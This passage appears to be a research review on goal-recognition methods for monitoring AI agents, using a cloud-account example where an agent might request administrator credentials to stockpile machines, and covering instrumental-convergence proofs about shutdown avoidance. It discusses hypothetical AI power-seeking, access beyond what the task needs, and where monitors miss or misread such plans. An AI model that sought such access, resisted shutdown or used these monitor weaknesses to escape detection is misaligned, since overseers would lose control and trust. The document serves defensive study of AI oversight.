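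They tried the conversion on plan libraries for simulated soccer teams. A run forward followed by a kick fitted at least one library, but the sequence fitted none when the player turned toward another player between the run and the kick. A planner working from a description of the actions could have included the turn in a plan, though perhaps not an optimal one.

That last condition is a serious problem in the cloud account example. Suppose the agent can finish the report in three actions, and requesting the credential would add a fourth. No optimal plan for "report" includes the request, so the 2009 method eliminates "report", as Kautz and Allen's method did. In the earlier grid example, where the agent takes a roundabout path, the 2009 method would eliminate all six destinations.

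### Comparing two costs

In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner replaced the pass-or-fail test with a probability. For each goal G, the recognizer finds the cost of two plans:

- c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order.
- c(G, Ō) is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not.

The planner needs no changes. The recognizer adds a marker fact to the planning problem for each observed action. The marker becomes true only if the agent takes that action after the earlier observed ones. The recognizer then runs the planner twice for each goal, once to find a plan that reaches the goal with the last marker true and once to find a plan that reaches it with the last marker false. With three goals, the cloud account needs six planning runs.

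The method assumes that an agent is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. Specifically, P(O | G) is proportional to exp(−β · c(G, O)), and the probability of not seeing the observed actions is proportional to exp(−β · c(G, Ō)). These two probabilities have to add up to 1, which gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ)), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, Ō)

If the cost of reaching the goal is the same with or without the observed actions, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 1/2. If the cost is higher without them, Δ is negative and the likelihood is higher. If every plan for the goal includes them, Δ is −∞ and the likelihood is 1.

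The positive constant β measures how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. If β is close to 0, cost hardly affects the agent's choice, so every likelihood is close to 1/2 and the observations barely change the odds. If β is large, the agent almost always takes the lower-cost option. At β = 1, one extra unit of cost makes a plan about 2.7 times less likely.

Comparing the observed behavior with a plan that avoids it can distinguish goals that a comparison with the optimal plan can't. In an example from Ramírez and Geffner, an agent on a grid moves up one cell. Its goal could be L, M or R, which all lie above it, but only M lies directly above. Moving up is on a shortest path to each of them, so a comparison with the shortest path can't distinguish them. But an agent going to M would need two extra moves if it didn't go up first, while an agent going to L or R could start sideways without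 needing any extra moves. With β = 1 and equal priors, M has a probability of 47 percent, and L and R have 27 percent each.

Now take the credential request. The goals have to differ in their facts, so let "report" mean a report made on the first machine and "migrate" one made on the larger machine. Every action costs 1. The shortest plans are:

- For "report", load the data, run the analysis and write the report. The credential request would add a wasted fourth action.
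- For "migrate", request the credential, create the machine, copy the data, run the analysis and write the report. Without the credential, the agent has to arrange the machine through a colleague, which takes three actions instead of two.
- For "stockpile", request the credential, create a second administrator account and start two machines. Without the request, the agent has to take the four steps of finding and using a stored password.

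With priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and with β = 1, the results are:

| Goal | Cost with request | Cost without | Δ | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.269 | 0.90 | 0.763 |
| migrate | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.09 | 0.207 |
| stockpile | 4 | 7 | −3 | 0.953 | 0.01 | 0.030 |

The probability of stockpiling triples, but only to 3 percent. If there were no stored password and every stockpiling agent had to make the request, the probability would still be only 3.1 percent. The likelihood of the request given "stockpile" is already close to its maximum of 1, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how often agents with other goals make the same request.

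A larger β makes the wasted action in "report" count more heavily against it. At β = 5, "report" falls to 6 percent, "migrate" rises to 85 percent and "stockpile" rises to 9 percent. No value of β raises "stockpile" above 10 percent, because even an agent that never wastes an action would make the request for either "migrate" or "stockpile".

The priors matter more. If all three goals start out equally likely, as in most published experiments, the same evidence gives "stockpile" a probability of 49 percent.

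The result also depends on actions that the agent didn't take. Suppose the stored password is in plain view and logging in with it takes one action instead of four. Stockpiling then costs the same with or without the request, its likelihood falls to 1/2 and its posterior is only 1.6 percent. Counterintuitively, weaker security makes the official request less suspicious, because a stockpiling agent would have an equally easy alternative. (Weaker security might also raise the prior, as Carlsmith's conditions suggest.)

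Ramírez and Geffner point out that the formula uses only the optimal plan of each kind, regardless of how many there are. If only one of four optimal ways to stockpile began with the credential request, the formula would give a likelihood of 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. The difference could be large for a language model, which often has dozens of ways to do the same thing.

The formula also treats the goals as alternatives, so the list needs a separate entry for an agent that both writes the report and stockpiles machines. This is easier than with a library because the designer adds the combined goal "report and stockpile" and the planner works out how the steps fit together.

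### Landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) presents recognizers that use *landmarks* instead of computing complete plans. A landmark is a fact that must become true, or an action that the agent must take, at some point in every plan for a goal.

The recognizer finds landmarks by working backward from the goal. On the cloud account, every action that starts a spare machine requires administrator access, so administrator access is a candidate. To check it, the recognizer removes all the actions that provide administrator access and tests whether the agent could still reach the goal. To simplify the test, it assumes that no action makes a true fact false. If the agent can't reach the goal even under this assumption, the candidate is a landmark. The credential request is not a landmark, because the agent could use the stored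 password instead.

The landmarks for "stockpile" are:

- The agent has an ordinary account.
- The agent has administrator access.
- Its administrator access is permanent.
- The first spare machine is running.
- The second spare machine is running.

The recognizer then counts how many landmarks the agent has achieved for each goal and ranks the goals. In an example with blocks, a robot that may be spelling RED, BED or SAD lifts E off A and puts it on D. Pereira and colleagues find that it has achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so RED ranks first. These counts include some landmarks that were true before the robot moved.

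They use this count to shorten the goal list, for example before running a planner on the goals that remain. They propose two other scores for recognition. The *goal-completion* score is calculated by finding the share of landmarks achieved for each fact that a goal requires, then averaging those shares. The *uniqueness* score gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share. A landmark that belongs to three goals on the list counts for a third as much as one that belongs to a single goal.

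On the cloud account, suppose the company has granted the credential, and that the only landmarks true at the start are the agent's account and, for "report" and "migrate", the presence of the data on the first machine. The scores are:

| Goal | Simple count | Goal completion | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | 2 of 5 (40%) | 40% | 22% |
| migrate | 2 of 6 (33%) | 33% | 17% |
| stockpile | 2 of 5 (40%) | 67% | 31% |

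"Stockpile" ties for first on the simple count and leads on the other two scores. Its lead is largest on goal completion because administrator access counts three times, as a landmark for permanent access and for each of the spare machines. These percentages are not probabilities. With the priors used earlier, about 97 of every 100 alarms raised by a credential request would be false.

The scores also come late, because in a real company the agent would achieve the landmark only when someone granted its request.

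Another problem is that the goal-completion score never falls, so an agent that used its credential to migrate and then gave it back would keep the points toward "stockpile". But some actions can rule out a goal. If the agent deletes the only copy of the data, the recognizer can drop both "report" and "migrate".

Pereira and colleagues prove that once the recognizer has seen every action of the complete plan, the true goal always gets the highest goal-completion score, possibly tied with others. This guarantee is useful for diagnosing a finished plan but not for raising an alarm early. The proof also excludes lists in which one goal is part of another. Suppose the company adds "hold an administrator credential" as a separate goal to catch careless requests. That goal would reach 100 percent as soon as the company granted the request, and it would rank above "stockpile" until the agent had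 finished stockpiling.

### What the designer has to supply

| Method | Needed from the designer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cover | Plan library | The smallest sets of plans that explain the actions |
| Pending set | Plan library; probabilities of goals, methods and next actions | A probability for each goal, with several goals possible at once |
| Cheapest-plan test | Action descriptions and costs; goal list | The goals that remain possible |
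| Cost difference | Action descriptions and costs; goal list; priors; β | A probability for each goal, adding up to 1 |
| Landmarks | Action descriptions; goal list; how close to the top score a goal must be | A ranking of the goals |

A designer could start a library for the cloud account fairly quickly, but finishing it would be hard because someone would have to think of every way to gain administrator access. A planner can combine actions into a route that nobody had thought of, but only if the designer has described those actions correctly. Describing them is manageable for an agent with twenty fixed tools. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no fixed list of actions, so the designer would have to group its commands into broader types, such as "creates an account".

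For an alarm, methods that return probabilities have an important advantage over those that return only a ranking, because the company can weigh a 3 percent chance of stockpiling against what it would lose by interrupting a harmless run. The landmark method is faster, though, and its ranking could help the company choose which runs to examine with a slower method.

### Combining the library and the planner

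*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its framework uses a *hierarchical task network*, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, as a library does, but also gives each basic action the preconditions and effects that a planner requires. Höller and colleagues (2018) also used such networks, but their recognizer could only accept or reject a goal, whereas the new framework gives each goal a probability.

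It models the agent's behavior in three stages:

1. The agent breaks its goal down into basic actions. Where it has a choice of methods, it is more likely to choose a cheaper one, and β again measures how much more likely.
2. The agent puts the actions in order. At each step it picks at random among the actions that are currently possible, much as in the pending-set model.
3. The agent carries out some part of the plan, and the recognizer sees all or some of those actions.

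Because considering every possible plan would take too long, the recognizer uses a planner to find one plan that must include the observed actions and one that doesn't have to, then compares their probabilities under this model. It does this for only a few goals, usually those with the shortest plans that fit the observations.

The third stage can make long plans harder to recognize early. The number of actions the agent has completed is unknown, and in their main experiment Zhang and colleagues treat every possible number as equally likely. An agent with a five-action plan could have completed zero to five actions, so the chance that it has completed exactly one is 1/6. For a 40-action plan, the chance is 1/41. If "migrate" takes five actions and a long version of "stockpile" takes 40, this assumption alone makes the first action nearly seven times less likely under "stockpile". Zhang and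 colleagues point out that people also favor explanations with a shorter plan. A company worried about long plans would need a different assumption about how much of the plan is complete.

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on simulated cooking, where the agent could be making any of more than 1,000 combinations of dishes. After the first 20 percent of the actions, the framework's top answer was correct 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.0 percent for the 2018 recognizer. After 40 percent, the figures were 44.0 and 32.6 percent. After 60 percent, the framework did worse, at 75.5 percent against 80.9. They attribute the result at 60 percent to the test data, which came from agents that always followed an optimal plan, while their model allows for agents that don't.

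The early result depends more on the shortlist than on the probabilities. The recognizer shortlisted at most five goals, and at the 20 percent mark the true goal was among them only 22.3 percent of the time. In the other cases, no ranking of the shortlisted goals could have found it. On the cloud account, a company could always keep "stockpile" on the shortlist, but this would require extra planning runs.

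On a second benchmark, Monroe, the framework's top three answers included the true goal 65 percent of the time after a tenth of the plan, or about one action. The 2018 recognizer was right 30 percent of the time, but it gave only one answer, so the comparison favors the new framework. Both reached 100 percent after 30 percent of the plan. Unlike "migrate" and "stockpile", most goals in Monroe require different actions almost from the start.

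The new framework is also meant to handle stray actions. Zhang and colleagues took a run in which the agent was making spaghetti carbonara and inserted a single action, adding milk to another pot. The 2018 recognizer concluded that the agent was also making vanilla pudding. When the inserted action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pot, the recognizer found no explanation. In theory, the new framework would keep carbonara as a possible goal and lower its probability. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have a planner that can insert actions from outside the task network. The cloud account example would depend on this untested feature, because the credential request is most likely a stray action by an agent that is just writing its report.

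## Inverse planning and agents that choose imperfectly

An agent that is only writing a report may still request a credential it doesn't need, so a recognizer has to allow for wasted actions. The cost-difference formula does this by comparing whole plans, while *inverse planning* evaluates one choice at a time. In inverse planning, the recognizer models the agent as usually picking actions that suit its goal, calculates how likely each observed choice would be under each goal, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

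Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as a model of how people understand each other's behavior. An agent in state s with goal G takes action a with probability

P(a | s, G) = exp(β · Q(s, a, G)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, G))

The sum covers every action a′ the agent could take. Q is the value of an action, here minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. Researchers call this rule a *softmax*. As in the cost-difference formula, a higher β means the agent picks the best option more reliably.

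The recognizer applies Bayes' rule again after each action, with the last posterior as the new prior.

### One choice on the cloud account

Suppose the cloud agent can start by loading the data or requesting an administrator credential, and every action carries a penalty of 1. "Report" takes three actions if the agent loads the data first and four if it requests the credential first. "Stockpile" takes five actions if it loads the data first and four if it requests the credential first. For either goal, the worse first action adds one action to the total, and the agent picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β)).

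| β | Chance of the request under "report" | Chance under "stockpile" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 20 |

With the earlier priors of 0.01 for "stockpile" and 0.90 for "report", the odds of "stockpile" against "report" start at 1 to 90. The request raises them to about 1 to 55 if β is 0.5 and to about 1 to 4.5 if β is 3. The request is therefore much weaker evidence of stockpiling when it comes from a careless agent than from a careful one. If the company assumed a β of 3 for an agent whose β was really 0.5, it would overstate the odds of stockpiling by a factor of 12.

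If the agent gets the credential and then loads the data instead of creating a second account, the same ratio applies in the other direction and returns the odds to 1 to 90, their value before the request.

### Comparing the model with people

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model against human judgments. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked destinations. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each destination.

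Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, people thought it was probably not heading for the destination just beyond the gap, since it would have taken the shortcut to get there. They inferred much less from the same path when the wall had no gap.

In the second experiment, people saw longer paths and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same dot would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each version's answers and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

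| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible sub-goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The "latest move" rule, which assumes that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved toward, did surprisingly well because any sensible method gives the same answer in most mazes. The rule failed when the latest moves fit two destinations equally well and only the earlier part of the path could distinguish them.

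The fixed-goal version could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted people's answers best at a β of 0.5, compared with 2 or more for the other versions. Similarly, a recognizer with too simple a model of goals will rate an agent as careless, and will then treat all of its actions as weak evidence about its goals.

Allowing the goal to change could greatly affect the odds in the cloud account example. Suppose the agent loads the data, runs the analysis and only then requests the credential. With β = 3 and a fixed goal, the odds of stockpiling after the request are about 1 to 1,800, because both steps of the report are evidence against stockpiling. If the recognizer instead allows a 1 in 1,000 chance, after each action, that an agent writing a report switches to stockpiling, the odds are about 1 to 46. The higher that chance, the faster the recognizer discounts old evidence, and a company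 that set it too high would get an alarm from almost any unusual action.

The sub-goal version is closest to what the company needs, since a power-seeking plan passes through an instrumental sub-goal. In the third experiment, people inferred a sub-goal more readily when the detour was long and when several paths from different starting points went through the same place. The model reproduced both patterns. A sub-goal makes a detour more likely, but a more complicated goal has a lower prior, so one small detour isn't enough to infer a sub-goal. By the same reasoning, an agent that obtained administrator access during ten unrelated tasks would be more suspicious than one that did so once.

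These correlations measure agreement with people and are only weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers drew the paths themselves and told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. A recognizer that imitates people will repeat any mistakes people make in interpreting AI agents.

### Agents that plan a short way ahead

The softmax rule assumes that an agent knows the value of every option and makes mistakes only when it occasionally picks a worse one by chance. But many real mistakes come from not looking far enough ahead. For example, an agent may load a large file, run out of memory and only then realize that it needs a larger machine.

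Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a limit, follows the best partial plan it has found and then searches again. The limit is a random number of states, 38 on average in their main tests. The search itself is also slightly random. Their recognizer, SIPS, works as follows:

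1. Create several hypotheses for each goal on the list, ten in the main tests. Each combines the goal with a partial plan that such an agent might have made.
2. When a new observation arrives, raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lower the weight of the others.
3. Extend a hypothesis only when its plan has run out or the agent has reached a state that the plan didn't anticipate.
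4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones. In an optional further step, bring back goals that now look plausible again, or replan from the point where a hypothesis went wrong.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of its hypotheses.

One test environment for SIPS is a maze where an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. In one run, the agent picked up a key, opened a door and then turned back for a second key. An agent with limited foresight would do this if it wanted the blue gem, which lay behind two doors, and SIPS switched its guess to blue as soon as the agent turned back. A softmax recognizer kept favoring the yellow gem because it assumes an agent may well undo its earlier moves by chance.

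In another run, the agent used its only key on the first door and could no longer reach the blue gem. SIPS still inferred that the blue gem was the agent's goal. A recognizer based on Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison could not have done so, since no plan for reaching the gem remained. This matters for monitoring because a failed attempt to gain power is still a warning. If the cloud agent locks itself out while trying to create a second administrator account, the company should want to know what it was trying to do.

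The table shows results on runs by agents with limited foresight, after the first quarter of each run. The percentages show how often the true goal ranked first, and the times are averages per step.

| Environment | SIPS | Softmax | Cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 46%, 2.3 s | 33%, 0.2 s | 33%, 7.7 s |
| Keys and gems (3 goals) | 75%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 90%, 3.1 s |
| Block words (5 goals) | 80%, 4.4 s | 37%, 61 s | 100%, 39 s |
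| Intrusion (20 goals) | 58%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 330 s |

SIPS easily beat the softmax recognizer, mainly because the softmax recognizer has to calculate the value of every action in advance and didn't finish doing so in the larger environments. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had the softmax recognizer focus on states from the test runs, which would be impossible in real use, it ranked the right intrusion first 92 percent of the time.

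The cost comparison was more accurate than SIPS in three of the four environments, but much slower. Few of these runs ended in irreversible failure, which is where SIPS has its main advantage. The cost comparison's rankings were better than its probabilities. On the intrusion runs, it always ranked the true goal first but gave it only a 42 percent probability on average, compared with 52 percent for SIPS.

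The planning of the agents in this table matched SIPS's model of planning exactly. The researchers also tested SIPS on other agents, after three quarters of each run. On runs by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in the block puzzle. When the block-puzzle agent used a crude estimate of its distance from the goal, the figure fell to 43 percent. Giving SIPS the same crude estimate didn't help, so the agent's behavior was probably too random to reveal much about its goal.

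SIPS also treats every goal on its list as final. To detect an agent that seeks standing access as a step toward something else, the company would have to list that access as a separate goal.

### Behavior alone doesn't separate goals from mistakes

Both the softmax rule and SIPS fix in advance the kinds of mistake an agent can make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the agent's behavior alone isn't enough to learn what kinds of mistake it makes.

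An agent can be described by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors. The behavior is a *policy* π, a rule that gives an action for every state. A pair (p, R) explains the behavior if p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. An observer who knows only π therefore can't rule out any reward function. More data about the agent's behavior wouldn't help, because π already specifies what the agent would do in every state.

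Suppose the cloud agent requests the credential, creates a second administrator account and starts two spare machines. All of these explanations fit:

- It wants to stockpile and is good at it.
- It wants nothing and simply follows these steps.
- It wants as little access as possible and always picks the worst action for that purpose.

The last one follows from the softmax formula, though it sounds absurd. Since β · Q = (−β) · (−Q), an agent with the opposite goal and a negative β makes each choice with the same probability as the original agent. Baker and colleagues exclude this agent by requiring β to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption but doesn't come from the data.

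Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation "it just follows these steps" is among the simplest, since it needs little beyond the policy. A sensible account of a person would be longer because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

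### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People regularly infer each other's goals and often agree on them, so they must share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make. Designers can build such assumptions into a recognizer.

Giving the recognizer a list of possible goals is already a strong assumption, because it excludes every goal not on the list. A list with only "report", "migrate" and "stockpile", for example, excludes an agent whose goal is to avoid access. The recognizer must still distinguish an agent that stockpiles well from one that writes reports badly, which requires a good model of the agent's mistakes.

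Suppose an agent needlessly requests an administrator credential at the start of five separate report tasks. The recognizer assumes that the agent has the same goal each time and that its slips are independent, with β = 1. Each request multiplies the odds of stockpiling by 2.7, and five of them multiply the odds by 148. If the odds start at 1 to 90, the probability of stockpiling rises to 62 percent. But if the model picked up a habit in training of beginning every task this way, whatever its goal, the likelihood ratio is 1 each time and the probability stays at about 1 percent.

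The same five log entries support either figure. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, repeated detours were good evidence of a sub-goal, but here they could equally come from a repeated mistake.

Watching the agent in more varied environments could help. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it in a wide enough range of environments determines its reward function, except for changes of scale that don't affect its choices. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this may not work for an agent that makes mistakes. For example, the company could set up a copy of the account where the credential gives no extra access. An agent that wanted to stockpile would stop asking if it understood the change. An agent with a fixed habit would keep asking, but so would a stockpiling agent that hadn't understood the change. With this test, the company can tell the two apart only if it knows what the agent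 is likely to misunderstand.

People can often guess what kinds of mistakes other people will make. A tired employee might forget a password or misread a form. Language models make stranger mistakes, such as calling tools that don't exist or confusing the real Reddit with a copy of it, as some of Song and colleagues' agents did. The softmax rule fits such errors poorly because it treats a mistake as less likely the more it sets back the agent's goal, and a confused model may make a mistake that badly sets back its goal in nearly every run. Copies of a model also tend to share its quirks, so a thousand runs with the same odd action don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

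Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, argue that language models can appear irrational because people judge them by standards they weren't trained to meet. They also find that methods for modeling another agent often require restrictive assumptions and some prior knowledge of it. Inverse planning can include more complicated motives. For example, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, add a wish to influence what observers believe. But each added motive gives the recognizer another way to explain the same log.

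Standard tests of goal recognition are a poor measure of how serious this problem is. According to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), the plans in existing datasets all come from one type of planner, which searches forward from the starting state. A recognizer could do well on them and still fail on an agent that plans differently. The paper proposes generating several different plans for each goal and testing whether the recognizer can handle them all.

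### Learning an agent's habits from examples

A company can run an AI agent many times and record its behavior, which helps with monitoring it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) builds a goal recognizer from such recordings. For each goal on the list, it trains a policy to imitate recordings of the agent pursuing that goal, mistakes included. When a new run begins, GRAIL compares the agent's actions with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy comes closest. This comparison is fast because it doesn't use a planner.

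They tested three ways of training the policies. The simplest, *behavioral cloning*, trains the policy to predict the recorded action in each state. The other two also run the policy in the environment and adjust it until its behavior is hard to distinguish from the recorded behavior. The results are F1 scores, which equal 1 when a recognizer makes no errors and fall with false alarms and missed cases.

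The test of systematic bias used a 9-by-9 grid with goals in the top right and bottom right corners. The agent started on the left, midway between them, and always took a shortest path, going north then east to the top goal and east then south to the bottom one. After seeing 20 to 40 percent of a path, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1 score of 1. The comparison method, GRAQL, scored only 0.3 to 0.5, about what guessing would give. GRAQL learns good routes by trial and error, and had mostly learned to go east first for either goal.

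This shows that a recognizer can use habits that it would miss if it assumed optimal behavior. But the test was easy for GRAIL, because with these two habits the agent's first move reveals its goal. If the agent had gone east first for both goals, learning its habits wouldn't have helped at that point. The same could be true of the cloud agent if it begins every task by requesting a credential.

In a harder test, the agent made pointless turns before each move. With six possible goals and 10 percent of the path visible, the three versions of GRAIL scored 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.31 for GRAQL. With 30 percent visible, they scored 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.57. GRAQL was slightly better when the agent behaved optimally and there were only two or four goals. These experiments were small, with seven training paths and three test paths for each goal, and the scores varied a lot between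 runs. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm whose movements were noisy, GRAIL scored up to 0.4 higher than another method with 2 percent of the motion visible.

Other researchers estimate a particular limitation instead of copying behavior as a whole. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models agents whose memory fades. In simulated navigation, its method recovered how good an agent's memory was from fewer than 100 steps. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers what an agent fails to pay attention to, and applies the method to simulated drivers in real traffic scenes. These methods need less data about each goal, but someone has to guess the right kind of limitation first, and it's not obvious what that would be for a language model that invents tools.

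GRAIL avoids this guess by requiring each recording to be labeled with the agent's true goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann say behavior can't provide. In the grid, Elhadad and colleagues knew the goals because they had set them. A company could label its ordinary runs "report" because that was the assigned task, but if a few of those agents were stockpiling, GRAIL would learn their actions as a normal part of report writing.

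The company would also need recordings of an agent pursuing "stockpile", and it presumably has none. It could instruct the agent to stockpile in a copy of the account and record what it does. But an agent that stockpiles on instruction may act quite differently from one that starts on its own, and the policy for "stockpile" would then be trained on the wrong behavior. The company would also have to make all the recordings again when it switched to a new model.

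## How early plans with shared first steps can be told apart

Since both "migrate" and "stockpile" begin with the credential request, even a recognizer that knew the agent's habits perfectly might not be able to tell them apart at that point. A general argument suggests that power-seeking plans will often be hard to recognize early:

1. Early gains in resources and access help with many different final goals.
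2. An action that agents take for many different goals does little to distinguish those goals.
3. An agent's early actions therefore rarely reveal its final goal.
4. A safety alarm may not need the final goal. It may need only the sub-goal, such as standing administrator access.
5. However, agents doing permitted work often seek the same sub-goal.

Whether a company can get an early warning depends mostly on how often permitted work overlaps with power-seeking, which the company can partly control.

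### Why different goals might share their first steps

The idea that resources help with nearly any goal is part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips would both benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off.

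Turner and colleagues support this idea with a proof that, in certain environments, most reward functions favor keeping options open. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome and another leads to several similar ones. For any reward function that favors the single outcome, swapping rewards between outcomes produces several reward functions that favor the other action. Environments where someone can shut the agent down often have this symmetry, because shutdown leaves the agent with only one outcome.

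That proof covers agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many agents that don't. The extension applies when the process that determines the agent's behavior is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it toward the larger set of options.

Neither result accounts for training, which makes some goals more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals consistent with the agent's behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to seek the coin would behave the same as one that learned to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the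 end.

Now suppose a trained agent enters a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar's proof works as follows:

1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down the best choice.
2. Pick a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. Swap the reward of that state with the reward for shutting down.
3. The new goal still fits the training, because the agent visited neither state then.
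4. Under the new goal, the agent does better by carrying on. It can collect the larger reward repeatedly, whereas it can shut down only once.

If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor carrying on, and no two goals share a counterpart. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 percent when n is nine. The swap works only if the agent values the future enough. If the agent needs three steps to reach a state where it can stay, the discount rate γ must be above about 0.62.

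This result means that avoiding shutdown is poor evidence about an agent's goal. With nine such states, avoiding shutdown would rule out at most a tenth of the agent's possible goals, while accepting it would rule out at least nine tenths.

### What the theorems leave out

Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that the goal is a random choice from those consistent with its training, and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The last assumption fails on the cloud account, because an agent with a new administrator credential can still go back to writing reports. The preferences it learned in training therefore still affect what it does next.

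Thorstad objects that theorems of this kind assume almost nothing about the people who design AI agents. A company that trains an agent on thousands of reports will probably get an agent whose goals have a lot to do with reports. Thorstad also points out that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown aren't the same as seeking power. Both Thorstad and Carlsmith note that power can be useful without being worth pursuing.

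Thorstad mainly criticizes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Some of these criticisms matter less for an alarm on a cloud account, which is concerned with much smaller steps. But the difference between what is useful to an agent and what it will pursue still matters for a recognizer, because a likelihood describes what an agent with a given goal would do.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the same two claims. In one example, an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices become more likely. Gallow finds biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping present desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias toward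 survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis and measures power by the set of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the option with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that option.

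But real choices usually involve a trade-off, and then there may be no fact about which option gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves this with an example. In the version with four outcomes, one option lets the agent veto an outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth should veto the fourth, because it will then certainly get an outcome it likes, while the other option would give it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes just one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, because this gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Someone who doesn't know how many of the outcomes the agent likes can't predict which option it will choose.

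Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. An administrator credential gives an agent something like that power within the cloud account, but requesting it takes time and someone may refuse. The credential would therefore plausibly help with many goals, but the company would have to measure how many agents would ask for it, because that number doesn't follow from the theorems.

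### How one model's answers changed during training

A related study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open language model, at 16 points in its training. At each point, the model answered the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover six kinds of behavior, including evading shutdown, hacking and self-copying. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behavior in question.

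| Point in training | Answers showing the behavior | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math and coding problems. The rate of instrumental behavior ended below where it started instead of continuing to rise, which suggests that training toward an objective does not always encourage such behavior. Between the first and last rows, 13 prompts stopped producing the behavior and 3 began to. The rate also dropped in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, though the researchers tested that model only at the beginning and end.

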